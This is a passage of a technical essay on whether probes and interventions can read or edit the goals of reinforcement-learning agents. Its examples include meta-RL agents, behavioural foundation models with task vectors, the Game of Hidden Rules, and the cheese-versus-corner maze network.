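A trained network won't satisfy these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how far it falls short. They run both agents on the same histories and train a small network to act as φ. The state dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the translated states and the other agent's actual states. The output dissimilarity is the difference in return between the original agent acting on its own states and the other agent acting on the translated ones. Both measures are taken in both directions, and all four values have to be low.

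An ordinary probe measures only one of these, the state dissimilarity from network to belief. Suppose an agent on the cart kept a list of everything that had happened to it. A good enough probe could work out the ideal belief from the list and score perfectly, even though the agent had done no inference. Measuring the dissimilarity from belief to network would reveal the problem, because many different lists lead to the same belief, so the list can't be recovered from the belief.

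Untrained recurrent networks also retain traces of their inputs, somewhat like that list. Both studies found that the recurrent layer could be easy to translate into the ideal belief even before training.

The memory can also fail in the opposite way, by holding too little. If it never changed, anyone could predict it perfectly from the belief, but it would contain no information about the goal. So a low error in predicting the network's memory from the belief is not enough by itself either.

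The output measure tests more than whether the belief can be read from the network. In the direction from belief to network, the researchers convert the ideal belief into a network state, feed it to the part of the network that chooses actions, and compare the rewards. This is close to an intervention, and if the rewards do not drop, the network can act on a state built only from the belief. However, the belief they write in is always the correct one for the history. To find out whether the state selects the goal, someone would have to write in the wrong belief and check whether the cart drove to the wrong end.

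### Good behaviour with an untidy memory

Both agents came close to the best possible return on the latent goal cart. On the oracle bandit only the predictive agent did. RL² learned to pull the oracle lever first, but did not use the answer consistently. The dissimilarities below are averages over training runs, in hundredths, and lower is better:

| Measure | RL², recurrent layer | RL², bottleneck | Predictive agent, recurrent layer | Predictive agent, bottleneck |
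| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart: states, network to belief | 0.64 | 2.35 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Cart: states, belief to network | 36.02 | 30.51 | 32.78 | 13.16 |
| Cart: outputs, network to belief | 33.37 | 33.68 | 15.56 | 15.83 |
| Oracle bandit: states, network to belief | 0.51 | 6.45 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Oracle bandit: states, belief to network | 53.72 | 51.29 | 39.33 | 2.33 |
| Oracle bandit: outputs, belief to network | 22.18 | 12.01 | 3.24 | 3.26 |

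Comparisons are safest within a row, because the two directions predict different things. The first row is roughly what a probe would report, and by that measure all four layers contain the belief about the cart's goal. RL² does badly in the second row. So an agent can behave almost optimally, and a probe can read the right belief from its memory, even when that memory doesn't resemble the ideal belief.

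I would not conclude that RL² believes something false about the goal.

The errors in the first row are too small for that. The second row shows that its memory also holds information that the belief leaves out, such as the order in which the rewards arrived. Some of this extra information may be necessary. The ideal state for the cart is a single number, the probability that the goal is at +1. But to stop at the goal, an agent also needs its position, which can reach the action only through the bottleneck. That might be why even the predictive agent scores 13.16 here.

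The improvement from prediction is also limited to the bottleneck. On the cart, the predictive agent's recurrent layer is nearly as far from the ideal belief as RL²'s, and on the two-armed bandit it is further away, at 21.37 compared with 11.43. A narrow layer alone does not produce the improvement, since RL² has a bottleneck of the same size.

In the oracle bandit, probe results can depend heavily on the layer. RL²'s belief about the target lever is easy to recover from the recurrent layer (0.51) and harder to recover from the bottleneck (6.45), though both figures vary a lot between training runs. The part of the network that chooses the lever receives only the bottleneck's output. A researcher who probed the recurrent layer could therefore report that the agent had understood the oracle's answer, even though the agent often failed to act on it.

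A more extreme case appeared when Kuo and colleagues removed the Kullback–Leibler term from the predictive agent's training. On the oracle bandit, the error in predicting the belief from the bottleneck rose from 0.08 to 24.4, while the error in predicting it from the recurrent layer stayed at 0.14. The error in predicting the bottleneck from the belief barely changed, from 2.33 to 2.64. The bottleneck looks like the memory that holds too little, because it is easy to predict from the belief but lacks much of what the belief contains. Removing the term had a mixed effect on the cart, where the error in predicting the bottleneck from the belief fell from 13.16 to 3.22 but the error in the other direction rose from 0.24 to 1.75.

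Kuo and colleagues argue that the tidier memory helps the agent with unfamiliar tasks. They trained agents on the dynamic Tiger task with listening that was right 70% of the time, then tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, compared with −25.56 for RL². The predictive agent also learned faster when they trained it on oracle bandits whose target was among the first five levers and then moved the target to the other five. These results fit the argument, but the two agents differ in how they learned as well as in their memories, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible.

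Even a perfect score on all four measures would not show whether the cart agent stores its goal separately from its physics. The controls never changed, so "the goal is at +1" and "driving right earns reward" always had the same probability, and the test can't distinguish them. Adding the reversible motor from the worked example would separate them, because the ideal belief would then cover both the goal and the motor, and a memory that held only which command earns reward would no longer be enough to recover it. Duan's random environments would allow part of the same test, since the ideal belief about their rewards and transitions is easy to update, although the ideal policy is not easy to compute.

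### Transplanting a memory

The maze study by Li and colleagues, which found that a recurrent agent's hidden state settles into a loop, also tested the effect of changing that state directly. An agent in a new maze usually searched for about 250 steps before it settled on a good route. When the researchers gave the agent a hidden state from an already settled agent at the start of an episode, the typical search fell to about 50 steps.

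The researchers then tested which part of the memory was responsible for the advantage. They identified the directions in the hidden state that varied most closely with the shape of the agent's route. The advantage remained when they randomised everything except those directions, and disappeared when they randomised only those directions. This is much better evidence than any probe score that the memory controls behaviour.

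It is less clear what the memory contains. Each maze had its own walls, start and destination, and the analysis compared hidden states with whole routes, so the transplanted state could hold the destination, a map of the walls, or just a sequence of turns. Moving the state into a maze with the same destination but different walls would help distinguish these possibilities. If the agent still headed for the right place by a new route, the state would have to contain something like a goal.

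### The Game of Hidden Rules

Not every agent of this kind has a recurrent memory. The agent that Tan and colleagues trained on the Game of Hidden Rules is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it works from a record of up to eight previous moves along with the current board. The board starts with nine objects. The agent picks an object and a bucket, and the game accepts or rejects the move according to one of two hidden rules:

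| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

Colour, size and position make no difference. The rules disagree about every shape, so the first sensible move reveals the rule whether or not the game accepts it. The best strategy is therefore to try one rule and switch if the move is rejected. This leads to one mistake in half of the episodes and none in the rest. Tan and colleagues express this as an ideal error rate of 0.5/9, or about 0.056. In the episodes they show, the agent follows this strategy with its weights frozen, so the switch must come from the record of earlier moves. They describe this behavioural evidence as qualitative.

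To examine the agent's internal states, they used the sparse autoencoder from the worked example. It has to reconstruct the network's activations from only a few active features at a time, which makes each feature more likely to correspond to something a person can recognise.

They scored the features against eight concepts: the four shapes and four buckets that the agent could choose. For a concept such as "bucket 2", they collected the features that were precise enough, meaning that the agent was choosing bucket 2 in at least a set share of the cases where the feature was active. They then measured recall, the share of bucket-2 decisions on which at least one of those features was active. Recall averaged 0.824 for shapes and 1.000 for buckets over precision requirements from 30% to 98%.

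The perfect score for buckets means that at least one sufficiently precise feature was active on essentially every decision with a given bucket, but the group was also often active when the agent was choosing something else. When each feature was required to be at least 80% precise, the agent was choosing the bucket in question only 51.3% of the time that any feature in the group was active. For shapes, the figure was 72.2%. The group is less precise than its individual features because each feature adds its own false positives.

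A more basic limitation is that none of the eight concepts is the rule. The autoencoder's bias towards the parts of a move, noted earlier, comes from the third term of its training loss. If h is the vector of activations, ĥ its reconstruction, z the list of features, ℓ the agent's preferences among actions and ℓ̂ a prediction of those preferences from z, the autoencoder minimises

‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + 0.1 · ‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

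The first term favors accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the list sparse, and β sets how strongly it does so. The third favors features that predict what the agent is about to do.

In one example, the agent tries to put a triangle in bucket 2 under rule 1, and the features for "triangle" and "bucket 2" are active. The game rejects the move. On the next move, the features for "triangle" and "bucket 3" are active, and the game accepts. The active features change with the agent's strategy, but features that encode only the move would change in the same way, so the example doesn't show whether the agent also encodes the rule.

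A probe that reads the agent's planned move could easily be mistaken for one that reads its goal. Any correct pairing of shape and bucket fits exactly one of the two rules, so once the agent is playing correctly, a probe that could read the planned move could identify the rule every time. The parked cart example has the same problem, except that there the position reveals the answer. Probing before the agent has picked an object would reduce the problem, but the input would still include the record of earlier moves. After the first informative move, a flexible enough probe could identify the rule from that record.

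Another problem is that an accepted move removes the object from the board, so the hidden rule determines both the goal and the dynamics. Some other versions of the game tie the two together even more closely. In *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023), the rule can change during play, but only after a successful move. A version suited to a goal probe would use one hidden mapping to determine which moves earn reward and an independent one to determine which objects disappear. Researchers could then train the probe under one disappearance rule and test it under another.

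## Agents built with a separate code for the reward

In the agents from the previous section, training determined where information about the goal was stored. Other designs reserve a place for it, so a researcher knows where to look. These designs differ in how well they separate the goal from the physics, and even a code that is easy to read may not show which goal the rewards were meant to express.

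### VariBAD's shared belief

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gave an adaptive agent an explicit belief about its task. A recurrent encoder reads the history of states, actions and rewards and outputs a normal distribution qₜ over a short vector m. Two decoders use m to predict transitions and rewards. The training objective has the same form as for Kuo's predictive agent, except that the decoders predict the whole run, including steps that have not happened yet, rather than only the next step.

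The policy receives the current state and qₜ. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that this policy is an ordinary network, unlike the recurrent one in RL². What the agent has learned from its history can therefore affect its actions only through qₜ. In the experiments, as in Kuo's, the encoder learned only from prediction errors.

The reward decoder works as a built-in probe. In a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal, Zintgraf and colleagues used it to compute the probability of a reward in each cell while the agent explored. The probability dropped to zero in cells that the agent had visited without finding the goal. Once the agent found the goal, the distribution over m narrowed almost to a point. The agent's search was close to ideal, and from the third episode on it matched an agent that knew the goal.

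Although the reward decoder predicts only rewards, m can mix reward and physics because both decoders use the whole vector. For example, a task might consist of a goal position g and a wind strength w, and m might have two entries. An encoder that stores (g + w, g − w) allows predictions as good as one that stores (g, w), since a decoder can recover g or w by adding or subtracting the entries. But with the first encoder, a researcher who changed one entry to move the goal would also change the agent's belief about the wind. The experiments could not reveal such mixing because four of the tasks varied only the reward, and the fifth varied only the physical parameters of a walking robot.

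Petangoda, Pascual-Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Skill Embeddings for Reinforcement Learning*, used two codes instead of one. Each training task was labelled with its dynamics and its goal, and the system learned a separate embedding for each label, so tasks with the same goal shared a goal embedding whatever their physics. In a pole-balancing task with three cart masses and three target positions, they trained on six of the nine combinations. The policy sometimes solved a missing combination without further training, which is a behavioural version of the cross-physics test. But the agent cannot work out the labels for itself, and it needs more training to find an embedding for a new goal or new dynamics.

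### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Zero-shot reinforcement learning needs neither labels nor rewards during its main training phase. It aims for an agent that can take almost any reward function afterwards and act on it without further training. Researchers often call such agents behavioral foundation models. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe the standard procedure:

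1. From recorded behaviour without rewards, the system learns features φ(s), a list of d numbers that describes each state s.
2. Any list z of d weights then defines a reward function r(s) = φ(s)ᵀz, the weighted sum of the features.
3. The system learns "successor features" ψ(s, a, z). These are the discounted sum of the features that the agent can expect to meet if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy for z. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward is ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz.
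4. The policy π(a | s, z) learns to choose the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz, for many different z.
5. At test time, someone supplies a sample of states sᵢ with their rewards rᵢ. Least squares finds the z that minimises Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)ᵀz)², and the agent acts on that z.

If Φ is the matrix with one row of features per sample, the solution is z = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr, provided that the inverse exists.

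In the worked example, the cart's average reward is gx − 1, where x is the position and g is the goal, +1 or −1. With features φ = (x, 1), least squares gives z = (g, −1) on average, so the first weight identifies the goal. Reversing the motor changes where each button leads, and therefore ψ, but it doesn't change z, so reading the goal from z passes the cross-physics test by design.

Jajoo and colleagues stress that these methods offer near-optimal behaviour only for rewards that can be written as a weighted sum of the features. They also found that features trained only to predict the next state's features grew more alike during training, which shrinks the range of rewards the agent can represent. Adding a penalty on overlapping features prevented this.

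### Adding a code for unknown physics

The cart also shows a limitation of the standard procedure. If half the training data came from carts with a reversed motor and the agent could not tell which carts those were, the two buttons would have the same average effect, so the agent could have a perfect z and still not know which button to press.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, showed this problem in forward-backward models, a common type of zero-shot agent. When trained on grids whose doors varied from episode to episode, such a model averaged over futures across the grids and learned a policy that suited none of them. Grigsby and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated humanoid robot that had to copy recorded movements. Its tracking error under familiar conditions was 117.2 when it trained with constant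 wind and gravity, and 132.7 when they varied. A learned code for the physics reduced the error to 121.5.

Bobrin and colleagues' remedy, Belief-FB, adds a transformer that reads a short record of states and actions and outputs a vector h. The transformer learns by predicting next states, and its output doesn't depend on the order of the transitions. The network that predicts the agent's future then receives h along with the task vector z. Belief-FB computes z only from reward samples, as the average of r(s)B(s), where r(s) is the reward at state s and B is a learned map from states to vectors. Since all environments share B, the same rewards at the same states give the same z under any physics.

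Even if the record leaves out rewards, h can still contain information about the goal. If the record came from an agent already pursuing a goal, the states it visited could reveal that goal, as the parked cart's position did. At test time, Bobrin and colleagues used a record from random exploration, which avoids this problem.

A second version, Rotation-FB, draws the training values of z from a cone around h instead of from all directions. This improved performance but makes the codes less separate, because z carries information about the physics during training. A probe given only these values of z could tell some environments apart.

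The experiments included a four-room grid with hidden doors and walls, a four-legged robot walking in wind, and a manipulation environment with varying friction. The agent in the grid saw only its coordinates, so a change of layout looked to it like a change of physics. The walking robot trained on 16 wind directions from three quarters of the circle and faced four from the remaining quarter in the test. For comparison, one agent received an exact label for its training environment instead of h. Higher scores are better:

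| Agent | Four rooms, seen | Four rooms, new | Wind, seen | Wind, new | Friction, seen | Friction, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward-backward | 0.25 | 0.15 | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| With environment label | 0.90 | 0.10 | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The environment label is perfectly readable, but it was useless in new environments. The vector h generalised better, probably because similar environments get similar vectors. In the wind task, the vectors lay almost on a circle, and their angles matched the wind direction even for the four new winds.

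The record has to be long enough to identify the environment. In the grid and in a similar maze, performance was poor when the transformer read less than one 100-step episode, and reading more than one did not help further.

### New ways of finding z

Two papers from late 2026 change the last step of the procedure. In October, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, argued that least squares is a poor way to choose z when high-reward states are rare. A z can fit the many low-reward states well and still misjudge the few that matter. Their method sorts the samples into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N. Starting from the least-squares solution z₀, it adjusts z to reduce

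log Σ_{s in G} exp(−φ(s)ᵀz) + log Σ_{s in N} exp(φ(s)ᵀz) + λ · mean[(φ(s)ᵀz − φ(s)ᵀz₀)²]

The first two terms raise the predicted reward in G and lower it in N. The third term keeps the predictions close to those of least squares, and λ sets its strength.

The features and the policy stay the same, so any improvement comes from z. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, average success rose from 32.6% to 45.3% with one type of learned features. With another type, it rose from 31.1% to 39.1%, slightly above the 37.7% of an agent that received its goal directly. The method was also less sensitive than least squares to the number of features. In one maze, success with least squares fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500, while the new method reached 79.6% with 500.

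These results make it harder to read z as both a summary of the rewards and an instruction to the policy. The least-squares z has, by definition, the smallest average squared error on the reward samples, yet the same policy reached its goals more often with a different z.

In November, Grigsby and colleagues removed the need for a ready-made reward sample. Their agent, MetaBFM, collects rewards as it acts and keeps updating its estimate of z, a technique they took from an earlier method, OpTI-BFM. A separate code represents the physics. MetaBFM learns this code by predicting features of the next state and inferring which action the agent took.

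MetaBFM also has two settings, α and β, that determine where its goal information comes from. With both at 0, the policy follows z. With α at 1 and β at 0, it explores. With both at 1, it responds to rewards directly, much as RL² does. The policy's reward inputs are multiplied by β, so when β is 0 the policy learns about the rewards only through z. When both settings are 1, the policy's own memory also receives the rewards, and the goal may be stored there instead of in z. A researcher who read only z could then miss the goal, even though the network is the same.

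Following z helped most with goals unlike those in training. In the Wind task, Grigsby and colleagues excluded goals in the upper-left quarter from training. The agent that followed z did much better on those goals than a standard meta-reinforcement learning agent, and it kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training runs had lasted only three. In another experiment, a simulated walker was rewarded in training only for walking forward. When it was tested with rewards for crouching or walking backward, the standard agent did not follow the new reward, while the agent that followed z continued to improve.

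### Cheese or corner

None of this helps if the reward samples do not distinguish between two goals. Take an invented maze with two features: φ₁ is 1 when the agent is at the cheese, φ₂ is 1 when it is at the top-right corner, and both are otherwise 0. Suppose that the cheese was in that corner in all 100 reward samples. In ten of them the agent was there and received a reward of 1, and in the other 90 it was elsewhere and received 0. The total squared error is

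10(1 − z₁ − z₂)²

which is zero whenever z₁ + z₂ = 1. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has 10 in all four places and therefore no inverse. The usual fallback is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest z₁² + z₂², and this gives z = (0.5, 0.5).

Now move the cheese away from the corner. Several values of z that fit the samples perfectly disagree about the new maze:

| z | Reward predicted for both together | For the cheese alone | For the corner alone |
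| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |

With z = (0.5, 0.5), an agent that maximised the discounted reward would go to the cheese or the corner, whichever was nearer. It might therefore appear to seek cheese in one maze and the corner in the next. Anyone could read its z exactly, but the weights would not show which goal the person who supplied the rewards intended.

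Even the equal split depends on how the features are scaled. If φ₂ were 2 at the corner instead of 1, the minimum-norm solution would be z = (0.2, 0.4). The corner would then account for 0.8 of the predicted reward and the cheese for 0.2, even though the maze and the rewards were unchanged.

Tu's ranking method would not help with the original features. Its loss depends only on z₁ + z₂, so training raises both weights equally. Using a probability distribution over z instead of a single estimate would at least reveal the problem. If the two weights start with independent normal distributions of variance 1, more of the same samples make z₁ + z₂ more certain but leave the variance of z₁ − z₂ at its starting value of 2. Adding one sample with a reward of 1 at the cheese, away from the corner, would change the least-squares answer to (1, 0).

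That remedy requires the agent to have both features. If its reward-free training data also always had the cheese in the corner, the two features would be identical, and nothing in the data would push the system to learn them separately. It might learn a single feature for "at the cheese in the corner", and then no choice of z could express one goal without the other.

### When the policy does not follow the code

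The task vector z records the reward, and changing it also changes what the agent pursues, because training optimises the policy for many values of z. This control over behaviour is the strongest of the three things a decoded goal could be. Here it follows from the design, but it is assured only within the range of z used in training. Zintgraf and colleagues warned that on unfamiliar tasks VariBAD's inference would be wrong and its policy would be unable to interpret a changed belief.

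Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, tested VariBAD on a larger grid, with 18 possible goal cells in training and 27 different ones in the test. It did well on the training goals but failed on most of the new ones. The built-in probe can also fail, since a similar reward decoder they trained learned to predict no reward in cells that had never held a training goal, whatever m contained. They got the decoder to use m by randomly hiding the cell from it during training.

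Their own agent also practised on imaginary tasks made by mixing the codes of real ones, and it reached 19 of the 27 new goals on average. But its policy had a separate encoder, and the network that produced m was not used to choose actions. So an accurate reading of m would show what the agent's task model had inferred, which might differ from what the policy was acting on.

MetaBFM failed on five new manipulation tasks, both when it followed z and when it followed rewards directly. Either z was wrong or the policy could not act on a correct z, and the failures alone are not enough to tell which. Comparing φ(s)ᵀz with the actual rewards would help. If φ(s)ᵀz predicted the rewards accurately, including at the states that solve the task, the fault would probably lie with the policy.

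## A maze agent that seeks cheese or the top-right corner

The maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have no memory and no part reserved for the reward. At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze, with a mouse for the agent and a piece of cheese for the goal. It outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions or staying put. With each new picture, the network has to recompute whatever sends the agent to one place and not another.

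In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these networks. The paper came out in October 2023, after a March blog post of the same title (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). Langosco's group had trained 15 versions of the network, each with the cheese somewhere in the top-right n × n squares of the maze, for n from 1 to 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the n = 5 version, which has 3.5 million parameters.

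The maze agent described earlier was trained with a region of size n = 1 and headed for the corner wherever the cheese was. With n = 5, an agent that just walked to the corner would usually miss the cheese, so training encouraged this network to look for it. Still, when the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally to neither.

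### When the agent goes for the cheese

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so you can't tell from the agent's route which of the two it is seeking. Mini and colleagues generated 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They also dropped mazes where the cheese was inside the training region, which left 5,239 episodes.

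The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. All three coefficients were negative, meaning that greater distances made the agent less likely to get the cheese:

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
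| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner has the most influence on whether the agent goes to the cheese. In one maze the agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

The third distance would be the most surprising influence, because discounting gives an agent a reason to care about the number of steps but not about the straight-line distance. It also has the weakest evidence. This distance has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, and it did not help in some regressions on a second batch of mazes. Its coefficient was zero or positive in four of the 13 networks that Mini and colleagues checked.

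Layout alone therefore predicts the agent's destination fairly well. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent samples its moves from a probability distribution.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network is convolutional, which means it passes small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers each, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in this layer whose activations followed the cheese when they moved it. Channel 55, for example, was positive where the cheese was and mostly negative elsewhere.

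They then tested whether the rest of the network used these channels to locate the cheese. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of the 11 channels, and substituted them into the run on the first maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the substitution should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls are. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the agent should behave in the first maze as if the cheese were in that other position.

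Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Some of the unchanged actions in the first test may not be failures, because the best move toward the new position may be the same, or the new position may be so far from the corner that the agent would ignore cheese there. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry information besides the position of the cheese.

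A broader measure gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Most squares in a maze have only one sensible move, which probably dilutes these averages. Still, the cheese-tracking channels disturbed behaviour more than the others, even when the cheese had not moved. The March post suggests that the 11 channels may simply have more influence on the output than most.

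### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues also set a target manually by fixing one activation in channel 55 at +5.5 on every step. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this "retargeting", they took the shortest path from the start to a target square and computed

P = (∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ))^(1/t)

where t is the number of steps and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of the correct move at step i. This is the typical probability per step of staying on the path. With the cheese removed from the maze, P averaged 0.647 on 13 × 13 mazes when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The difference is larger than it looks. On a ten-step path, 0.647 per step gives a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target, and 0.695 gives 2.6%. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either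 edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Retargeting worked best for squares near the path from the agent's starting point, at the bottom left, to the top-right corner, partly because the agent tends to go that way without any edit. But the edits raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance from that path.

The agent's treatment of real cheese probably explains much of the rest. To reach a square far from the path to the corner, the agent has to turn away from the corner, and it often fails to do that even for real cheese. An edit to channel 55 seems to act like cheese at the edited location, so the agent may ignore it for the same reasons. When the researchers substituted channels from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top right. In the comments on the March post, one of the team guessed that retargeting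 succeeded about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

Another edit, the "cheese vector", seems to affect where the network registers cheese. The researchers recorded the activations at the starting square with and without cheese in the maze, and took the difference. Subtracting this vector at every step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

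Subtracting the vector didn't work for every cheese location, which suggests that it doesn't reduce the agent's attraction to cheese in general. The March post proposes that subtracting it hides the cheese at one location. That would also explain why adding it does nothing, since the network can already detect the cheese there. But in a few mazes, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects, so this can't be the full explanation.

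### What draws the agent to the corner

The top-right corner contains no object for a channel to track. To look for an equivalent of the cheese vector, Turner, in *Maze-solving agents* (2023), edited a maze so that its open squares extended higher at the top right. The "top-right vector" is the activations for the edited maze minus those for the original. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and a vector from one maze often worked in another. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes.

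Turner thought the vector might increase the priority of going to the corner. But the two mazes differ only in layout, and a reader suggested that the vector makes the network register a path to the corner that isn't there. This would explain why subtracting the vector had little effect, because there was no such path to remove. Another reader argued that if the vector encoded an attraction to the corner, subtracting it should have weakened that attraction whether or not there was a path. The experiments do not settle this, but the failed subtraction favours the path explanation.

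A follow-up in July 2023 began with the network's last convolutional layer. It compared mazes that differed by one wall, which changed the first move towards the cheese from up to right. Several channels corresponded to directions of movement. High activity in channel 121 accompanied moves up, and high activity in channel 73 accompanied moves right.

In mazes like those used in training, when channel 73 was highly active at the decision square, the cheese was to the right 98% of the time. When the channel was highly active but the cheese was outside the training region, the cheese was to the right only 33% of the time, and in the other 67% the path to the right led to the corner. The agent went right 98% of the time in both settings.

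The follow-up then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the agent upwards, but it isn't evidence of a stored goal of reaching the corner, because suppressing upward moves would help in those mazes regardless of what had activated the channel.

The follow-up tentatively suggests that many components each push for a particular move and the final layers add up the pushes. The agent then goes in whichever direction has the larger total. If this is right, the network may never represent "cheese" or "corner" as its current goal.

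Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, confirmed that the agent is drawn to the corner even without cheese. In a maze with no cheese, it moved up with a probability of more than 80%. In another test maze, it chose left over up with a probability of 96%, so it does not simply prefer moving up.

### Where the cheese is and whether the agent will go there

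A probe on the 11 channels could accurately predict where the cheese is, but it would be reading the layout rather than the goal, because the channels can mark the cheese correctly even while the agent walks to the corner.

Mini and colleagues compared mazes with short and long paths from the decision square to the cheese, while the straight-line distances from that square to the cheese and to the corner stayed the same. The agent was much less likely to go for the cheese when the path was long. A code for the cheese's position shouldn't change when only the walls do, so it can't account for the difference.

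Trim and Grayston found a related case using saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the image affects the network's output. In a maze where the cheese and the corner were equally far from the agent, the area near the cheese strongly affected the output, but the agent moved towards the corner. This shows that a network can respond strongly to an object without its agent going there. However, it is only one maze, and influence on the output does not prove that the network had located the cheese correctly.

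A reader of the March post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese was. One reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to the cheese, so changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location also changes its motivation. Another was that different channels seem to encourage the agent to seek cheese under slightly different conditions.

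I think "belief" is the better word for what the edits to channel 55 changed.

Changing the marked position changes where the agent goes if it is pursuing cheese, but may have no effect if it is pursuing the corner. The channels therefore supply a destination when the agent pursues cheese, but they don't determine which goal it pursues.

### Probes on networks with different goals

*High-level interpretability*, a research post from September 2023, comes closest to a goal probe for these mazes. It trained probes to decode the cheese's position from the activations of three networks: one that sought cheese, one that sought the top-right corner, and one with random weights. In the middle and later layers, the probes did best on the cheese-seeking network. The post also added a red gem that had no value to the agent. In the later layers of the cheese-seeking network, the gem's position was much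 harder to decode than the cheese's, and about as hard to decode as it was in the random network.

The gem is a useful control because both objects have a position but only one is relevant to the agent's task. However, the gem was harder to detect even in the raw image, so the comparison is not quite fair. According to the post, the method also cannot distinguish an objective from other information that the network uses to choose actions. The method can compare networks by which objects they track, but it does not show which goal a single network will pursue in a particular maze.

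*Exploring shard-like behavior*, from September 2024, found that closeness to the cheese had the strongest effect late in the network, especially in the layer that feeds the critic's estimate of future reward. That layer is a sensible place to look for a comparison between cheese and corner, but nearby cheese should raise the estimate whether or not the agent is about to go to it.

### What a probe for the winning goal would need

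The labels for such a probe should come from the agent's behaviour, with a separate label for runs that reach neither the cheese nor the corner. A single run gives a noisy label because the agent's moves are partly random. A better label would be the probability that the network assigns, at the decision square, to the move towards the cheese.

The researcher should record the activations before the agent reaches the decision square, while both goals still require the same next move. At the square itself, a probe could succeed just by reading the "up" and "right" channels. Activations recorded earlier might still encode the upcoming turn rather than the goal, so the directions of the two goals need to vary. One could train the probe on mazes where the cheese is up and the corner is right, then test it on mazes where these directions are swapped. A probe that had learned "up means cheese" would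 be wrong almost every time on the second set, much as the probe for the product code failed when the cart's motor was reversed.

The probe would also have to beat the regression on the three distances, which reaches 82.4%. An even better test would compare mazes that match on all three distances but lead to different outcomes. The network has no memory, so a powerful enough probe on the current image could match any probe on its activations. Using an image probe as a baseline is therefore informative only if the probes are simple.

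*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. It trained linear probes to predict where the agent would later move and which way it would push the boxes, and compared them with a baseline. A similar probe on the maze network might predict the whole route from the starting square and show whether it led to the cheese. But a network could represent a route without representing the reason for it.

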